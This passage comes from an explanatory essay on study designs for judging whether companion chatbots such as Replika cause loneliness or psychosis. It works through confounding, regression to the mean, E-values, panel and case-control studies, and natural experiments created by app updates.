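The paper's results table appears to show that lonely language rose by only 3% among Replika users, but fell by 43%, 47% and 30% in the comparison groups. Most of the gap in loneliness would then come from people who never used Replika becoming less lonely, or at least writing less about loneliness.

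Matching itself could produce such a pattern through regression to the mean. Suppose a Replika user and a nonuser both average 6 for distress in the first year, but the user's long-run average is 6 and the nonuser's is 4. The nonuser was having an unusually bad year, which is why they matched. If scores in successive years have a correlation of 0.5, we would expect the user to stay at 6 and the nonuser to fall to 5. Difference-in-differences would then give an estimated effect of 1 extra point of distress, even though Replika had no effect. Another year of earlier posts would help show whether this happened, because if it did, the two groups would have been further apart in that year.

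### What the posts leave out

As with heavy use in the MIT trial, a third factor could explain a link between companion use and distress. A breakup, for example, could drive someone to a companion chatbot and also make them miserable. Matching on posts would catch this only if people wrote about their breakups early enough. The researchers matched people on a year of posts, so someone whose partner left a week before they joined a Replika forum would have 51 ordinary weeks in that year, and many people never mention such things on Reddit. The study's 18 interviews suggest the problem is real. Many of the interviewees first tried companions when they were lonely or had no other support within reach, and one modelled a companion on a partner who had died. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out events of this kind.

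The share of posts that sound lonely could also rise just because people start posting about Replika. By definition, everyone has posts from Replika forums after their start date and none before it. People may write about loneliness there because that's what the forums are for. In one post that the paper paraphrases, the user asks whether Replika could help with loneliness after losing friends. Suppose 2% of a person's ordinary posts sound lonely, compared with 10% of their posts about Replika. If 7% of their posts after the start date are about Replika, the overall share rises to 2.56%, even if they feel no lonelier than before. That increase of 0.56 points is about as large as the ones in the table. Leaving out posts from Replika forums would be an easy check, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

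The study also covers only people who post on Reddit and call a chatbot "my Replika". Yuan and colleagues point out that these people are probably more engaged than the average user.

### Looking for hidden causes

Studies can avoid some of these problems, for example by starting the "after" period when each person first uses the chatbot, a date that company records would give. If a study starts it at the first forum post instead, that post may come after months of use, and the "before" year would then include some of the chatbot's effects. If Replika made a person lonelier in the first month and they joined a forum in the seventh, the study could miss the change completely.

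It also helps to compare people who start using a companion with people who start using something else. The ChatGPT group in the Reddit study partly accounts for the possibility that people interested in AI differ from everyone else. But many people use ChatGPT for work, so the comparison controls less well for loneliness. People who have just joined a dating app or an online support group might be a better match, since a recent breakup could lead someone to join either one or to start using a companion.

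Researchers can then check the matching by comparing outcomes the chatbot could not have affected, such as the death of a parent. If Replika users report more such deaths in the following year than matched nonusers do, the groups' lives probably differed in other ways too. Researchers can also analyze the data as if everyone had started using the app six months earlier than they did. Any "effect" that appears before people started using it must have some other cause.

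Finally, researchers can calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole result. A common measure is the E-value:

**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

The E-value is calculated from the risk ratio (RR), the risk among users divided by the risk among matched nonusers. In the Reddit study's matched comparison with people who didn't post about AI, lonely language differed by 63%. Treating this roughly as a risk ratio of 1.63 gives an E-value of 2.6, which means a hidden cause could explain the result if it were 2.6 times as common among users and made lonely posts 2.6 times as likely. A recent breakup or bereavement could plausibly meet both conditions for Replika users. A risk ratio of 10 would have an E-value of 19.5, and few hidden causes are that strong. The calculation covers only hidden causes, so a high E-value would not rule out problems with how researchers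 measured loneliness.

### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

If loneliness leads people to chatbots, it should tend to come before chatbot use. A panel study, which asks the same people the same questions several times, can check this order. Folk and Dunn (2026) did so in the year-long study mentioned earlier, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, four months apart, and 979 answered all four. At any one time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially, for instance to chat regularly or ask for advice about life decisions.

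The answer depended partly on how the researchers measured loneliness:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. The single question may have detected a kind of loneliness that the broader measure missed, or its result may be due to chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

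They also asked about major life events, a kind of hidden cause that the Reddit study could not measure. A breakup tended to precede lower social connection four months later, but not greater chatbot use. This counts somewhat against the breakup explanation. But someone who downloaded a companion the week after a breakup might have deleted it before the survey that recorded the breakup, and the survey four months later would then show no increase.

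Even when one thing clearly comes before another, it may not be the cause. If someone's friends gradually drift away over a year, the person may start chatting with an AI in spring and feel truly isolated only by autumn. The loss of friends would have caused both the chatting and the isolation, although the chatting came first.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, another panel study, found a different pattern. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were less lonely in the next survey, scoring about 0.9 points lower on the loneliness questionnaire for each additional standard deviation of perceived support. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about socialising, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The result is hard to compare with Folk and Dunn's because the study measured how supported students felt rather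 than how much they used chatbots. Students whom chatbots had disappointed would therefore count as having little support.

### Starting with people who have fallen ill

Studying first psychotic episodes by following users and matched nonusers would require enormous groups, as a trial would. A case-control study avoids this by starting with people who are already ill. Researchers would invite everyone in a region who has a first psychotic episode, along with people of similar age and sex from the same population. They would ask patients about their chatbot use in the months before symptoms began, and ask the matched people the same questions about the same calendar months. Where people agreed, researchers would check the answers against saved chats. Bergson and colleagues found many first episodes among their cases, but had to rely on whatever clinicians had thought to ask and write down.

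Suppose the study gives these results:

| | Heavy chatbot users | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episode | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| No psychosis | 20 | 180 | 200 |

**Odds ratio = (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 2.25**

Because first episodes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so heavy users would have about 2.25 times the risk of others (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 4.0). The table alone doesn't give the absolute risk, because the researchers chose how many patients to include. Estimating it also requires the base rate. If 10% of the population are heavy users and 26.6 in 100,000 people have a first episode each year, the annual risk would be about 53 in 100,000 for heavy users and 24 in 100,000 for others.

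This kind of study is feasible. *Childhood Adversities and Psychosis Across Populations* reports one that covered six countries and included 1,130 people with a first psychotic episode and 1,497 without. The patients were more likely to be male, unemployed and from ethnic minorities, and to have a parent with a history of psychosis. A study of chatbots would have to account for such differences.

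Only 41% of the 2,774 people who had a first episode at those sites took part, so self-selection could have a large effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who fall ill, 100 are heavy chatbot users, the same 10% as in the general population. If 80% of the heavy users but only 37% of the others join a study about AI, 80 of the 413 participants will be heavy users. The odds ratio will be about 2.2 even though chatbots have no effect. Researchers could reduce this risk by inviting people to a general study of life before psychosis, with the chatbot questions among many others.

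### When the illness comes before the chatting

Psychosis usually begins gradually. In the early phase, called the prodrome, people may sleep badly, withdraw from friends or become suspicious. *Can We Detect the Undetected?* examined the health records of 1,545 people with a first episode of psychosis. About 85% had signs of a prodrome, which typically lasted around 18 months. Someone in this phase might well spend more nights talking to a chatbot.

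Early illness that increases use could produce the entire odds ratio in the example. Suppose 20 of the 200 patients were heavy users before their prodrome began, the same share as in the comparison group, and the early illness then led another 20 to become heavy users. If researchers ask about the six months before the first episode, they will find 40 heavy users and an odds ratio of 2.25. If they ask about a period two years earlier, they will find 20 and an odds ratio of 1.

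Researchers should therefore ask about several periods, but the answers may still be ambiguous. If the odds ratio is raised only for the last few months, early illness may have led to heavy use, or heavy use may have set off psychosis within weeks. Chat logs might help separate these explanations by showing whether strange beliefs appeared before or after the person began chatting for hours.

For some purposes, it matters less whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the team at UCSF and Stanford hopes to find patterns in patients' chats that predict a crisis. A sudden rise in night-time chatting could be a useful warning even if it were only a symptom of the illness.

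### Comparing patients with themselves

People who develop psychosis differ from people who don't in genes, childhood and much else that researchers may not measure. One way to remove these differences is to compare each patient's chatbot use shortly before falling ill with the same patient's use at an earlier time. Patients whose use was the same in both periods tell us nothing about timing, so the calculation leaves them out:

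**Odds ratio = patients who were heavy users only in the later period ÷ patients who were heavy users only in the earlier period**

If 30 of 100 patients chatted heavily only in the month before their symptoms and 10 did so only in a month one year earlier, the odds ratio is 3. But chatbots are also becoming more popular, which could raise this ratio by itself. If 15 of 100 healthy people went from light to heavy use over the same year and 10 went from heavy to light, their ratio is 1.5. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2, a fairer estimate because it adjusts for the general rise in use.

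The comparison controls for traits that stay the same but not for circumstances that change. According to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*, the woman Pierre and colleagues treated told her doctors later that she had a tendency towards "magical thinking". She presumably had this tendency in her healthy months too, so it can't explain why she fell ill when she did. Lost sleep could explain the timing, because both of her episodes followed it. A gradual prodrome also changes over time, so the comparison doesn't control for it either.

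### When a company changes the chatbot

Sometimes an outside event changes people's chatbot use all at once, for reasons unrelated to their moods. Such a natural experiment can come close to random assignment. For example, when Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, so many users became upset that week that individual breakups can't explain it.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums from before and after the change:

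| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

To check that this wasn't seasonal, they compared it with the same dates in 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 12 points. A comparison with an unremarkable Replika update in June 2023 gave an estimate of 15 points.

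The update upset many people. When the researchers read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika. But we can't tell how many users became distressed, because the number of posts quadrupled and the people who wrote them may have changed. If the usual 93 posts a day were no more negative than before, the whole increase in negativity could have occurred with only 42% of the other 281 being negative. Following the people who had already posted in January would partly solve this problem.

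The event may also have distorted the Reddit study by Yuan and colleagues. Some long-time Replika users probably posted in a forum for the first time that February, to complain or to mourn. The study would treat that first post as the start of their engagement with Replika, and their grief as a possible effect of that engagement. The comparison groups can't correct for this because their members lost nothing in the event.

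Losing a companion doesn't simply reverse the effect of having one, just as in trials where people give up a chatbot. Grief shows that people were attached, but not whether the attachment was good for them. The restriction also coincided with a sharp fall in complaints about sexual harassment, so some users may have been better off.

A cutoff date in the Replika case could have made a better experiment. In March 2023, the company let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version. People who joined in the last days of January were probably much like those who joined a few days later, but only the earlier group got this choice. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of offering the old version, but only among fairly new users.

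ChatGPT went through a similar change in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to GPT-4o. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a later study by De Freitas's team covers both events, with 54,861 posts and seven surveys. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that both changes provoked a backlash, but that Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described a total loss. This fits the idea that companions create stronger bonds than assistants. But the companies also made different changes, and the people who post about ChatGPT differ from those who post about Replika.

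In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 events on 19 platforms, from restrictions to complete shutdowns, and used posts from before each event to predict what would have followed without it. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the events. Several kinds of distress rose more after changes that were more disruptive to the relationship with the companion.

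However, unless users had lost all access to their companion, an event made the list only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. Do and colleagues reasonably wanted to leave out trivial updates, but the rule partly selects events by their outcome. Suppose 100 updates have no effect, and distress in the forums happens to rise after half of them. If complaints attract attention mainly in that half, a study of the updates with documented complaints will find that distress usually rises. Shutdowns give cleaner evidence, because the researchers included them whether or not anyone complained.

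Character.AI's restriction on minors could show more about the effects of using a companion. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November. Namvarpour and colleagues describe teenagers who felt they had lost a way of coping and wanted time to adjust. These accounts deserve attention, but teenagers who were relieved to stop had less reason to post. A stronger study would survey 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, whether or not they used Character.AI, and compare how much each group's loneliness changed.

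*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that minors can easily evade the rule by signing up with a false age, and that young people reportedly still get in. This dilutes the effect, just as it does when trial participants ignore their instructions, so researchers could again need tens of thousands of people to detect it. They would also need a survey from before the rule took effect, and the month between the announcement and the restriction would have been just long enough to run one.
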